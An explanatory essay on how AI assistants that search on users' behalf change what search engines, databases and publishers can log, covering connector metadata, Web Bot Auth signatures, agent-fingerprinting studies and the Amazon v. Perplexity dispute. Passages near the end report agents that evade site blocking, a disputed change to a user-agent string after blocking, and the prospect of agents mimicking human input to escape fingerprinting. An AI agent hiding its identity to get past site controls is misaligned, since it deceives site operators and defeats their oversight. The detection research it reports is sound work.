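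The model identified between 5 and 15 percent of these people and wrongly flagged between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of the others. In the United States, roughly 130 people in a million develop the disease each year. At that rate, in a group of a million, the more permissive setting would flag about 20 of the 130, along with about 100 people who don't have the disease. The stricter setting would flag six or seven, along with about ten who don't have it. That could be useful for a disease this deadly, but the researchers had no medical records to confirm that any of the searchers were ill.

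A cloud-side agent would leave nothing to go back through. In this invented example, one person looks up three symptoms over two months:

| Date | Searches in a browser | Searches through a cloud-side agent |
|---|---|---|
| March 2 | Cookie 8f21: "itchy all over no rash" | Provider's address: "generalized itching causes" |
| April 10 | Cookie 8f21: "losing weight without trying" | Provider's address: "unexplained weight loss causes" |
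| May 5 | Cookie 8f21: "why is my pee so dark" | Provider's address: "dark urine causes" |

Each symptom has many harmless explanations, but the combination in one person might worry a doctor. The three queries in the right-hand column could just as well have come from three people.

Research on drug side effects also depends on linking each person's searches. *Web-scale pharmacovigilance* (White, Tatonetti and colleagues, 2013) examined the 2010 searches of about six million people for signs of an interaction between paroxetine, an antidepressant, and pravastatin, a cholesterol drug, which can raise blood sugar when taken together. Scientists had not reported this interaction in 2010, so people were unlikely to be searching because they had read about it. About 10 percent of the people who searched for both drugs also searched for terms related to high blood sugar, compared with about 5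 percent of those who searched only for paroxetine and 4 percent of those who searched only for pravastatin. These percentages can't be calculated from unlinked queries, however many there are.

Other health research needs only a count of searches in each region. The best-known example is Google Flu Trends. *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2009) compared 50 million common queries with official figures on doctor visits and kept the 45 that tracked flu best. The resulting estimates were about a day behind events, compared with one to two weeks for the official figures.

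Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) found in *The Parable of Google Flu* that Google Flu Trends' estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. They blamed this partly on changes Google had made to its search service, which altered what people searched for.

Delegated search would be a much larger change of this kind. The provider's IP address gives the location of a data centre instead of a patient, although the provider may pass on a rough location. The number of searches would change too, because ChatGPT searches far more on some paid settings than on free accounts, which often rely on OpenAI's own index. A flu outbreak could therefore produce a surge of searches at Google or hardly any, depending on which accounts people had. Researchers could correct for this if they knew how many searches assistants made and for whom, but the search logs don't show this.

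### Whose words are in the log

Query rewriting removes clues about why somebody asked. The woman with the dog might type "my dog chewed an oleander leaf, what do I do", and somebody who hates the neighbour's dog might type "how much oleander would it take to kill a dog". An assistant could plausibly turn both into "oleander toxicity dogs". A search engine would have some reason to treat the original questions differently, but not the identical rewritten queries.

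The cancer study depended on wording as well as linkage. Its researchers identified likely patients by queries that announced a diagnosis, such as those in which people said they had just been told they had pancreatic cancer and asked what to expect. An assistant would probably search for the prognosis or the treatment and leave out the announcement, since a web search doesn't need it. Researchers couldn't tell from the resulting query whether the user was a patient or, for example, a nursing student.

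When an assistant rewrites a user's query, this matters less for a keyword warrant if the search is for something specific. An assistant can't look up a house without its address, and might write the address more consistently than people do, so police would need fewer versions of it than the nine in Denver. General terms are a bigger problem. If a teenager asks how fireworks work, an assistant might well search for "low explosives", the technical name for the kind of material inside them. The log would then contain one of the phrases that police in Austin asked about, although the teenager may never have heard it.

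If a cloud-side agent sends that query, it at least doesn't lead directly to the teenager. A device-side agent could send it from the family's IP address or the teenager's own Google Account, and the log entry might look just like one that a person typed. This is arguably worse than losing the person's identity, because the log connects a real person to words that software chose. An investigator would have to ask whether an agent made the search before reading anything into its phrasing.

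### Warnings that nobody sees

Search engines also use queries to reach people. Someone who searches for ways to die may see a box with a crisis line's number, and someone who searches for child abuse material may see a warning that the material is illegal and an offer of confidential help. The search engine doesn't need the person's name or search history for this, but a person has to be looking at the page.

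Crisis-line boxes are familiar, but the evidence that they help is limited. *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?* (Cheng and Yom-Tov, 2019) examined suicide-related searches on Google and Bing over ten months in the United States, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Taiwan. People who saw a helpline notice were not detectably more likely to search for suicide prevention afterwards, while people whose results contained more pages discouraging suicide were somewhat more likely to. The paper concluded that the notices do no apparent harm and that any benefit to later searching is small. It still recommended showing them, which seems right, because a person who calls the number may never search again and so would not appear in the data as a success.

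The evidence is better for warnings about child abuse material. In 2013 Google and Microsoft began blocking results for many such searches, and Google put warnings above the results for more than 13,000 queries. Steel (2015), in *Web-based child pornography*, found that these searches fell by 67 percent in a year. Because the blocking and warnings began together, it is unclear how much the warnings contributed, and some people may have searched elsewhere.

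*Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users Attempting to Access "Barely Legal" Pornography* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with a fake website that advertised pornography with performers who had just reached adulthood. The researchers randomly assigned 419 visitors to see one of several warnings or none. Of those who saw no warning, 73 percent tried to enter the site, compared with about half of those warned that such material might be illegal or that police could trace IP addresses. The visitors were looking for legal material, so people determined to find child abuse images may be harder to deter.

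When an assistant does the searching, the warning may never reach the user. Search companies may leave a box designed for human readers out of the results they supply to other software. A scraping firm may receive the whole page and pass on only the results its customer wants. Even if the warning reaches the model, the user sees it only if the model includes it in the answer. The prospect of a police visit doesn't deter software, and the message about tracing IP addresses would be misleading because the address belongs to the provider.

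This may be the easiest of the four losses for a provider to make up for. The assistant is already talking with the person, has the question in the person's own words, and can give a crisis line's number in its reply. The search company can't give the number on the assistant's behalf or find out whether the assistant gave it.

### When the search engine owns the assistant

Much of this changes if one company runs both the assistant and the search engine. Google offers AI Mode, a conversational assistant inside its search service. If the woman is signed in and asks it about oleander, Google breaks her question into several searches and runs them itself. It can save the original question in her account's activity history, alongside her ordinary searches. Google can then still know who she is, what she searched for earlier and how she worded her question, and it can show her a warning on the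 same page.

A keyword warrant might also apply to such a question. The warrant that Google accepted in Denver covered searches for the address made through Chrome, Maps or "any other Google service". That phrase could plausibly include an assistant, though the police who wrote it in 2020 were presumably not thinking of one, and a court might read the phrase more narrowly. Given Google's share of the search market, this exception could cover much of delegated search.

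A company that owns both an assistant and a search engine could link searches to the assistant's users, but it doesn't necessarily do so. Microsoft owns Bing and sells an assistant called Copilot to businesses. In its documentation for Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft states that it removes user and employer identifiers from the queries Copilot sends to Bing. An employee's search can therefore reach Bing without a name attached, even though it never leaves Microsoft.

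## What database operators can no longer tell

Anyone can use a search engine, but a database may require a registered account, a paid licence or a committee's approval. The amount of information a database operator loses when an assistant does the searching therefore depends largely on what the operator requires for access.

### Databases that anyone can query

The National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI), part of the US National Institutes of Health, runs some of the best-known open databases in biology and medicine. When people search them on its website, its servers can log an IP address and a cookie, as any site's can. Software can search them through NCBI's E-utilities, a set of programs covering 38 databases, including medical literature and gene sequences.

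NCBI asks this software to include its name and an email address with each request. According to NCBI's *Entrez Programming Utilities Help* (2010, since updated), the address should be the developer's and "not that of a third-party end user". NCBI uses it to contact developers whose software breaks the rules. Software that sends more than three requests a second from one IP address also needs a key, which comes with an NCBI account and raises the limit to ten.

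Suppose the veterinary practice with its own agent had that agent search the medical literature for the woman with the dog. NCBI's log might contain something like this, with invented values:

```
198.51.100.77 - 14/May/2026 21:14:11 - esearch.fcgi?db=pubmed&term=oleander+poisoning+dogs&tool=vetassistant&email=developer@example.com
```

NCBI could write to the developer and ask them to slow the software down, but it couldn't tell the woman from anyone else who used the practice's website. The E-utilities identified software rather than its users long before AI assistants existed. NCBI loses a user's search footprint when someone who would once have searched on its website asks an assistant instead.

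A connector may not even identify a developer. The Entrez MCP Server, a third-party program that lets assistants search NCBI, works without a key, though its *NCBI API Key Setup Guide* recommends one for speed. If the woman runs the program on her laptop, NCBI receives her home IP address and perhaps a key linked to her NCBI account. If a company runs one copy for thousands of customers, NCBI may receive one address and one key for all of them. Because NCBI blocks offenders by IP address, one customer's excessive requests could get them all blocked.

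### Journals that recognise a university

Many journals and reference works don't require readers on a university campus to log in. The university pays for a subscription and tells the publisher which IP addresses its network uses, and the publisher's site opens articles to requests from those addresses. Off-campus readers usually go through a university login page or relay server. The publisher learns which university the reader belongs to, but often not who the reader is. The university may be able to identify the reader from its own network records.

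A request from an agent running in the cloud comes from outside the university's IP address range, so the publisher would normally treat it like a request from any member of the public. A student whose university pays for an article might then get an answer based only on the abstract. The publisher also can't tell which university the student attends.

An agent on the student's own laptop has the opposite effect. On the campus network it has full access, and the publisher may mistake it for the student. COUNTER, which sets the rules for counting the use of online journals, explained in 2025 that it wrote its rules on bots when users could not easily run agents or start large-scale scraping from inside a university's subscription. If an agent downloads hundreds of articles in an hour, the publisher can trace the downloads to the university, but only the university has a chance of identifying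 the student.

### How a connector works

Other services require a personal account. An agent that just fetches web pages has no login, so it gets only public content. A connector can give it access to the rest.

Suppose a veterinary poisons service offers a connector for ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Build an MCP server* describes how to set one up with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting assistants to other software. The service runs a program called an MCP server, which gives ChatGPT a list of *tools*. Each tool has a name, a description of when to use it and the inputs it accepts. One tool might be called "search_toxins" and accept the names of a plant and an animal.

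When the woman asks about her dog, ChatGPT chooses that tool based on its description and fills in "oleander" and "dog". OpenAI's servers send the call, the poisons service returns the matching records, and ChatGPT uses them to write its answer. The service receives the two inputs but not necessarily her question. It can verify that the call came from OpenAI, but OpenAI's *IP egress ranges* states that its published addresses don't identify "a specific user or workspace".

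To find out which customer is asking, the service can require a login through *OAuth*, a standard that lets one service use a person's account at another without learning the password. OpenAI's *Authentication* sets out the steps:

1. The first time the woman uses the tool, ChatGPT sends her to the poisons service's login page.
2. She signs in and approves the permissions that ChatGPT requests, such as permission to read records.
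3. The service gives ChatGPT a temporary code, which ChatGPT exchanges for an *access token*, a string of characters that represents her approval.
4. ChatGPT attaches the token to its later calls, and the service checks each time that the token is valid and covers what ChatGPT is asking for.

The service can then record her account with every call, even though the IP address is OpenAI's. But a company that looks for stolen accounts by checking for logins from unfamiliar places would learn little from calls that all come from OpenAI. ChatGPT users can also connect both a work and a personal account to the same service, and the model selects which to use for each request, so a question about an employer's business could end up in the history of a user's personal account.

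### The code ChatGPT sends when nobody logs in

Many connectors don't need a login, because they offer only public information. ChatGPT still sends them more about the user than it gives a search company. A developer posted a typical call on OpenAI's forum, in a thread called *_meta field now missing from tools/call POST request from openai*. Simplified, with invented values and a conversation code that OpenAI added later, the oleander call might look like this:

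```
tool: search_toxins
plant: oleander
animal: dog
openai/subject: v1/3f0c92d8-61ab-4e07-9c55-d20e7714b6fa
openai/session: v1/a91d40e2
openai/userLocation: Columbus, Ohio, US
openai/userAgent: Mozilla/5.0 (Macintosh; Intel Mac OS X 10_15_7) ... Chrome/148.0.0.0
```

OpenAI's current documentation describes "openai/subject" as an "anonymized user id" for rate limiting and identification. The ID is pseudonymous, like the number AOL gave Thelma Arnold. The next code identifies the conversation, and OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog* dates it to January 2026. ChatGPT may also send a code for the user's organisation. The location can include a city, a time zone and coordinates, which OpenAI describes as coarse.

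The user code lets the service group one ChatGPT user's calls, which restores some of the ability to link searches that search companies lose. The service can also slow down or block that user without shutting out everyone else on ChatGPT, which IP addresses don't allow. In 2023, in *Implementing rate limiting in plugins?*, a developer working on ChatGPT's early plugins noticed that the requests seemed to come from San Antonio and didn't show users' own addresses. Another participant suggested using the user or conversation code instead.

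The code doesn't include a name or email address, and the service can't use it to look one up. OpenAI's description doesn't specify how long a code lasts or whether a person has the same code at different services. In *OpenAI Apps*, another forum thread, a developer asked whether the code might change, since that would break any records built on it. The thread shows no answer. A blocked user who opened a new ChatGPT account would presumably get a new code. Services also depend on OpenAI continuing to send the codes. In the thread with the sample call, several developers reported that the whole block of user information had disappeared, and one later wrote that it was back.

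As in Arnold's case, a few hundred specific lookups under one code, together with a city, might be enough to identify a person. But the poisons service's log would usually reveal less than AOL's, because it contains only the queries sent to that service, in words ChatGPT chose. The log may also be incomplete, since OpenAI's *Security & Privacy* advises operators to remove personal data before writing logs and to avoid storing the raw text of prompts unless they need it. This is sensible advice for protecting users, but following it leaves less for an investigator to find.

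If ChatGPT opened the same database's public web page instead of using the connector, the entry for the woman's question would have neither the code nor the city.

### How many people are using the database

Operators also use their logs to count users, which helps them to justify their funding. The counts were rough before assistants became common.

The European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI) runs about 30 open biological databases. Its logs recorded 41 million different IP addresses in 2024, which Frontier Economics' *Open data* (2026) used to estimate about 520,000 users a year, or roughly one for every 79 addresses. The estimate allows for people who use several addresses, share one, or reach the data in other ways. Frontier Economics calls it conservative and says newer evidence on how addresses relate to users suggests the true number could be up to twice as high.

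An assistant could badly distort this calculation, because thousands of its users may reach a database from a small set of addresses. If the assistant answers from a saved copy, the database's log doesn't record them. Frontier Economics recommends that future studies take better account of modern ways of accessing the data. Its estimate already leaves out people who use other resources built on EMBL-EBI's data.

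Operators can also try to separate people from software. PRIDE, a protein database, has 159.3 million download records from 2021 to 2025. *Quantifying data reuse in proteomics using PRIDE downloads statistics* describes a program that sorts them into bots, institutional hubs and independent users. The program's page, *DeepLogBot*, attributes 88 percent of the traffic to bots, which leaves 19.1 million downloads. The program identified bots with 92.2 percent accuracy in a test, although language models helped to produce the labels it learned from. None of its categories fits an agent that downloads one dataset at a scientist's request. The program might well count that download as a bot's and remove a real user from the statistics.

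The United Nations has a similar problem with HDX, its platform for humanitarian data. In 2025 the platform had surges of 20 to 30 times its normal traffic. Even after filtering, it recorded four times as many unique page views as in 2024. According to the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Web traffic, AI bots and open data* (2026), some requests fall into a "grey zone" with nothing to show what sent them or why. The centre no longer considers the number of unique visitors a sufficient measure. It is experimenting with tracking groups of users by what they do, such as searching for a dataset and then downloading it.

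Open repositories, where universities and others make research freely available, also report heavy automated traffic. *The impact of AI bots and crawlers on open repositories* (Shearer and Walk, 2025) reports a survey by the repositories' international association. According to the Open Scholarship Policy Observatory, over 90 percent of the 66 repositories that responded had problems with aggressive bots. Repositories with bot trouble may have been more likely to respond. The survey covers all kinds of crawling and doesn't show how many requests came from an assistant working for a particular person.

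### What COUNTER counts

Publishers of subscription journals report usage under COUNTER's rules, and a library that sees little use of a journal may cancel it. The Scholarly Kitchen's *There's an Elephant in the Room, but Not in Your Usage Reports* (2026) points out that the usual measures assume the reader is on the publisher's own site.

COUNTER's *7.8 Internet Robots and Crawlers* requires publishers to exclude known bots from usage reports and says they should also exclude activity that people did not initiate. Delegated search is hard to classify under these rules because a person starts it but software opens the article. COUNTER previously told publishers not to count AI usage, according to NISO's *COUNTER Consultation on New Guidelines for AI Usage Tracking* (2026).

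In April 2026 COUNTER added an optional "Agent" category, which 97.5 percent of respondents to its consultation had supported, according to COUNTER (2026). Under COUNTER's *Best Practice on Generative and Agentic AI usage metrics* (2026), an AI system's response to a user's prompt counts once, however many queries the system sends to produce it. If the response draws on seven passages from one article, the article gets seven total uses and one unique use. Passages that the system retrieved but didn't use are not counted.

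A publisher can follow these rules for an AI tool on its own site, because it can see the prompt and the passages used to answer it. When ChatGPT opens an article, the publisher sees only the request and can't tell how many passages ChatGPT used, or whether two requests belong to the same answer. COUNTER expects outside services to report their usage to publishers. But the new counts are optional and COUNTER doesn't require an audit, so a publisher may receive no figures, or figures it can't check.

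When libraries compared their 2025 reports with those for 2024, they found that publishers' raw usage had risen sharply while the human usage in COUNTER reports had noticeably fallen, according to Library Learning Space (2026). Further investigation supported the suspicion that AI agents had caused some of the rise. A library that looked only at the human figures might cancel a journal that its students consult every day through an assistant.

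### Data that requires approval

Some databases vet each user. The National Institutes of Health keeps genetic and health data from research participants in a repository called dbGaP. To see an individual's data, a researcher has to describe a project, get their institution's backing and be approved by a committee. An assistant has no approval of its own, so it would have to work under an approved researcher's access. The operator therefore still knows who is responsible for a request.

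The operator of a restricted-access repository may no longer know who receives its data. Approval covers particular people and a particular purpose, and generally forbids passing the data to anyone else. If an approved researcher asks a cloud-based agent to analyse the records, a copy may reach a provider that the committee approving access never considered. The repository's log would show only permitted activity by an approved account. Operators already couldn't see what researchers did with downloaded files, but an agent makes it easier to share the data unintentionally.

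Some collections of pathogen data require registration. Users of GISAID, a large collection of flu and coronavirus sequences, must identify themselves and accept its terms. But NCBI's open databases contain the genomes of many dangerous viruses, and anyone can look one up without giving a name. If a search of a biological database could ever warn of an attack, the database's operator might well know little about who ran the search.

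NCBI's published reasons for identifying the software that queries it do not include such warnings. NCBI's *New API Keys for the E-utilities* (2017) lists the purposes of the keys as keeping the service fast, protecting it from attacks and other abuse, and learning how people use it. These mostly concern running the service, not what somebody might do with a genome. An operator that checked queries for signs of a planned attack might not announce it, so the published rules don't show whether any do. It is therefore unclear whether delegated search removes a warning system that someone was using or only the chance to build one.

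Such a system would have been difficult to build anyway. A student, a vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack could all request the same viral genome. To tell them apart, an operator would probably need to link each person's queries over months and know something about their work. An operator can do a weak version of this with cookies and IP addresses on a public website, but not with requests through the E-utilities. The operator also has no record of searches that people run on copies of its data. NCBI lets people download its whole collection of medical abstracts, and 36 percent of users in Frontier Economics' survey said they maintained a resource of their own that used EMBL-EBI's data.

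In 2025 and 2026, biosecurity researchers proposed *tiered access* to biological data. Most data would remain open, but people would need to prove their identity or get a project approved to see the small part that could most help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. An operator would decide in advance who can see this part, instead of trying to recognise a dangerous user from a log. A connector could work with this system if it required an approved researcher's login. ChatGPT's user code would not be enough, because the operator can't check whom it belongs to.

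The main objection to vetting is that it slows legitimate work, and researchers without a well-known institution behind them may find it hardest to get approval. The Centre for Humanitarian Data keeps logins to a minimum on HDX so that aid workers can get data quickly, and many biologists value open data for similar reasons. Restrictions also can't recall copies people already have. Access tiers therefore make most sense for new data that is unusually dangerous. For genomes that have been public for years, a login at one database would mainly inconvenience honest users, since anyone else could look for a copy.

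## Identifying the agent and identifying the person behind it

A connector that requires a login identifies the customer to the database's operator. Most tools for recognising AI agents identify only the software or the company that runs it, and leave the user unidentified, sometimes on purpose. For example, OpenAI's published lists of IP addresses identify its network but not the user.

### What a matching address proves

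OpenAI splits these lists by product. One file covers ChatGPT's connectors and similar integrations, and another covers the cloud version of Codex, its coding agent. A service that finds a request's address in one of these files learns roughly which product sent it, as well as which company.

The ranges can change, so OpenAI advises operators to download the files regularly. An investigator checking a request logged in May needs the list as it stood in May, because an address missing from December's list may have belonged to OpenAI in May.

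Address lists are weaker evidence for smaller companies, which often rent their computers. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, point out that the cloud company publishes the rented addresses as its own, the agent's operator publishes them again, and little ties the second list to the operator. An operator could buy its own block of addresses, but this is expensive, and the block may have a bad reputation from earlier use.

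If an address isn't on any list, the request could have come from a person, an agent running on a user's device, a scraping firm or a provider that didn't want the site to recognise it.

For connectors, OpenAI recommends a stronger check called *mutual TLS*. In an ordinary encrypted connection, only the website proves its identity, but with mutual TLS, ChatGPT must do so too. This still identifies only ChatGPT, not the user.

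### How an agent signs a request

Mutual TLS suits two companies that have arranged to work together. But an assistant that opens web pages may visit thousands of sites that have no arrangement with its provider. An *agent signature* is meant for this case. It is attached to a web request and proves cryptographically which operator's software sent it.

Meunier, of Cloudflare, and Major, of Google, published their current draft in September 2026 through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The method is known as Web Bot Auth. If the oleander question went to an assistant run from the invented domain assistant.example, it would work like this:

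1. The provider creates a *key pair*, two linked numbers. It keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign. Anyone with the public key can check a signature but can't produce one.
2. The provider puts the public key in a *key directory*, a small file at a fixed location on assistant.example.
3. When the assistant wants the oleander page, its software lists the parts of the request it will sign, adds the time of signing and an expiry time, and computes the signature with the private key.
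4. It sends the request with three extra lines. One holds the signature, one lists what the signature covers, and one, called Signature-Agent, gives the address of the key directory.
5. The plant site fetches the directory, or uses a saved copy, and finds the right key. It then checks that the signature fits the request and hasn't expired.

With invented values and some line breaks added, the request might look like this:

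```
GET /plants/oleander HTTP/1.1
Host: plants.example
Signature-Agent: sig="https://assistant.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "@path" "signature-agent";key="sig");
    created=1778793252; expires=1778793312;
    keyid="k7Qm2x"; tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:pR5vT0c8...:
```

Here "@authority" is the name of the plant site and "@path" is the page. The two long numbers are times in seconds since 1970, and this signature is valid for the one minute between them.

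Anyone can copy the name ChatGPT-User into a request, but signing as assistant.example requires a private key that matches its directory. The signature also works from any IP address, so sites don't have to update a list when the provider moves to a new data centre.

Meunier and Major write that a valid signature shows only that the holder of a key published at a particular address signed the parts of the message that it covers. It doesn't show that the operator is honest or that anyone authorised the request. An operator with a bad reputation can abandon its address and start again under another.

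If the log later becomes evidence, it matters which parts of a request the signature covers. The draft lets an agent sign little more than the name of the site. Anyone who copied such a signature could attach it to a request for any other page on the same site until it expired, and the draft recommends expiry times of up to 24 hours. The signature would then be decent evidence that the provider's software had contacted the site, but not that it had asked about oleander. The signature in the example above is better because it covers the page. Even that may not be enough on a search engine, since the query usually comes after the path in a web address, and the agent would have to sign the query as well.

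It is hard to tell how much traffic carries signatures. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) reports that bot-protection companies such as HUMAN and DataDome have added support for checking them. It also names four products that don't sign their requests: OpenAI's Atlas browser, Perplexity's Comet browser, and two open-source agents, Browser Use and Skyvern. Meunier and Major themselves note that most web requests are unsigned, and that a missing signature is no evidence that the sender is a person or is hiding anything.

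### Why the signature leaves out the user

The draft doesn't identify users even when everyone follows it. Meunier and Major exclude authenticating human users from the protocol, along with *delegation*, which here means proof that one party has authorised another to act for it. They expect a separate specification to cover delegation.

They also suggest that a key should represent a company or a role, such as a news aggregator's bot, rather than an individual user. They advise operators to change keys and to avoid signing information that would let others connect a user's activity in different places. If every user had a personal key, every site an agent visited could recognise that user, and sites could combine their records.

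This protects people who use a widely used assistant, because one company's key can cover all of its users. It does much less for someone who runs their own agent. In one of the draft's examples, Alice's agent signs as agent.alice.example and uses a remote browser run by another company. The browser adds its own signature, but a site receiving many of these requests could still group them by Alice's address. That address is about as revealing as a cookie, and possibly more so if the domain is registered in her name.

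The two signatures also don't establish who was responsible. They show that the remote browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that Alice's agent authorised the browser to act for it, let alone that Alice asked for the page.

### Recognising agents by how they behave

Because signing is voluntary, some researchers try to recognise agents that don't identify themselves. This technique, called *fingerprinting*, relies on small differences in how software connects to a site and uses its pages.

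*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes a fingerprinting system called MARK. Despite the paper's title, MARK identifies the agent's software, not its owner. The researchers set up a website with seven short tasks, such as entering an email address, answering a quiz question and finding a button that appears only when the mouse passes over a panel. They sent six agents (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern) through it 30 times each. Thirty people did the same tasks, and three conventional crawlers made 30 visits each.

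MARK recorded the timing of requests, the technical details of each encrypted connection, the descriptive lines browsers send with a request (*headers*), and what happened on the page, including key presses and mouse movements. A statistical model then learned to sort the visits by type.

Some agents were identifiable from their request headers. In 93 percent of AutoGen's requests, one line described the browser as Microsoft Edge and another as a version of Chrome that runs without a screen. In 89 percent of Browser Use's requests, the headers contained combinations that a normal browser wouldn't produce, such as those for an image request that didn't seem to come from any page.

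ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were hard to tell apart by their connections and headers, which were nearly identical. The model scored zero for recognising Gemini when it used either kind of record alone. It could tell the three agents apart by their key presses, mouse movements and other activity on the page. Using only this activity, it correctly classified every session, whether by an agent or a person, and it did so again when it used all the records together.

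That 100 percent doesn't include the crawlers, which left no behaviour to record because they don't run the small programs in web pages. The model could recognise them from their headers alone. It also did much worse at the start of a visit, with an F1 score of a little over 60 percent after three requests. *F1* combines how often the model is right when it names an agent with the share of that agent's visits it finds, and a perfect score is 100 percent.

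Wang and colleagues ran a larger experiment with more realistic tasks. On a specially built website, seven agents (Atlas, ChatGPT's agent, Claude for Chrome, Comet, Manus, Browser Use and Skyvern) booked a flight, shopped and replied to a forum post. Each agent made about 1,000 visits. For comparison, 56 students did each task three times on their own computers.

The FP-Agent model used two kinds of information. The *browser fingerprint* describes the machine, including its screen size, fonts and time zone. The *behavioural fingerprint* describes typing, scrolling and mouse use. The model's F1 score was 0.82 with browser fingerprints alone and 0.999 with behavioural fingerprints alone. The browser score was lower because Atlas, Claude and Browser Use could look the same when they ran on the same kind of computer.

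The agents behaved in obviously different ways from the students. Their mouse pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked, while the students' pointers moved across the screen. Claude normally filled in text boxes without pressing any keys. ChatGPT's agent pasted its text with Ctrl+V even when its browser reported that it was running on a Mac, where the shortcut is Cmd+V.

Wang and colleagues then turned on Cloudflare's free controls for blocking AI bots. FP-Agent had recognised all seven agents, but Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, which appears in its directory of bots that identify themselves. The other six finished their tasks. These results may not apply to Cloudflare's paid products, but many small websites presumably rely on the free controls.

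### How much of this would work on a real website

Both models achieved their near-perfect scores under favourable conditions, because they were tested only on kinds of visitors that were in their training data. A real website also receives new agents, and a model of this type has to assign them one of its existing labels, which may be "human".

The tasks matter a good deal too. Wang and colleagues tested this by training FP-Agent on two tasks and testing it on the third:

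| Task the model had not seen | F1 from behaviour alone | F1 from behaviour and browser fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| Forum | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Flight booking | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Shopping | 0.74 | 0.97 |

The right-hand column looks reassuring, but I would not lean on it heavily.

The browser fingerprints mostly reflected the machines the agents ran on, and the model was trained and tested on data from the same machines, so it may partly have learned to recognise the laboratory's computers. On a customer's computer, Claude for Chrome's fingerprint would include that customer's screen size and fonts.

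MARK has a similar weakness. To protect their volunteers' privacy, Kang and colleagues had them use the researchers' own laptop, so the connection records for "humans" may partly describe that laptop. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Skyvern also skipped the last task in all 30 runs. Because the model's input included the pages each visitor had opened, the skipped task could help it identify agents on this website, but perhaps not on any other.

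The fingerprints may not last, either. In the MARK experiment Claude typed text one key at a time, while Claude for Chrome in the other experiment usually didn't press keys. Both products use models from the same company, so a fingerprint may identify one product, or one version of it, rather than a provider. Developers could also add pauses and mouse movements to make an agent look more human. Neither study tested agents that were trying to escape detection.

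When ChatGPT fetches the oleander page without opening it in a browser, the site has no typing or scrolling to observe. It has only the connection, the headers and the timing, which were the less reliable records in the MARK experiment.

Even a perfect version of either system wouldn't identify the user. The researchers labelled each visit with the name of an agent, and the models classified visits by what each agent's visits have in common. If two people send ChatGPT's agent to the same site, its pasting and scrolling can help identify the agent but don't show which person sent it.

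Agents may remove a way of recognising people. Kang and colleagues cite a study by Crichton and colleagues that followed more than 150,000 users for two years and found that their browsing habits were highly distinctive and changed slowly. Combined with browser fingerprints, these habits identified people with an F1 score of 0.869 in a group of 100,000. A person who leaves the browsing to an agent no longer reveals those habits to websites.

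### When the site knows the customer but not the agent

When an agent running on the user's device works inside the user's own account, the site can identify the customer but may not detect that software is doing the clicking. Amazon and Perplexity have been in court over this since November 2025.

Perplexity's Comet is a web browser that runs on the user's computer and has an optional AI assistant. According to Smith (2026) in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, the assistant shops by sending screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, and only the browser on the user's computer exchanges data with Amazon. If the user is logged in, Amazon can record the visit under her account, as if she were shopping herself.

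Amazon had told Perplexity that its agents were not welcome. It wanted Comet's user-agent string to show when a customer had switched on the assistant, which would have let Amazon block it. Perplexity declined. The companies also dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed the string after Amazon first detected and blocked the assistant.

Amazon argued that Perplexity was breaking the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, by entering customers' accounts without Amazon's permission. In March 2026 a district judge found that Amazon would probably win and ordered Perplexity to stop during the case. On August 4 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancelled that order. Judge Smith, writing for three judges, reasoned that the law applies to a person or company that accesses a computer, and that Perplexity's assistant is a tool. On the facts before the court, it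 was the user who accessed Amazon, with the assistant's help.

The ruling has limited bearing on attribution because Smith confined it to who "accesses" a computer under an anti-hacking law and to the evidence in the case. He did not decide whether a customer is responsible for each page the assistant opens. If the assistant looked up weedkiller while shopping for garden supplies, the account would identify the customer but wouldn't show whether she had asked about weedkiller. Perplexity's servers might have a record of her actual request.

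Amazon has its own reasons for wanting agents to identify themselves. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools* quotes Perplexity's complaint that agents "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertising. But an accurate label would also help anyone who later had to interpret the account's history.

The appeals court left its ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Smith had noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service, and Amazon turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers showed.

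At a hearing in November, the judge suggested that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By December 1 she had cut parts of the amended suit but let the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*), so the case is still open.

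Amazon has blocked Muse, an assistant from Meta, complaining that it doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can't see passwords. Customers who sent Muse to Amazon began to see a message about an "unauthorized AI agent", so Amazon evidently has some way to recognise agents that don't identify themselves.

### Proposals to pass the user's identity along

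A provider could also send the site information about the user with each request. The three main ways to do this differ greatly in how much the site would learn.

The crudest method is to forward the user's IP address. Relay servers have long been able to do this, and *Forwarded HTTP Extension* (Petersson and Nilsson, 2014) set a standard for it. The relay adds a line to the request with the address of the computer it is acting for. An assistant's provider could do the same and sign the line, since Meunier and Major's draft allows an agent to include extra information in its signature. The plant site would then have the woman's home IP address, and police could ask her broadband company whose it is, as they do now.

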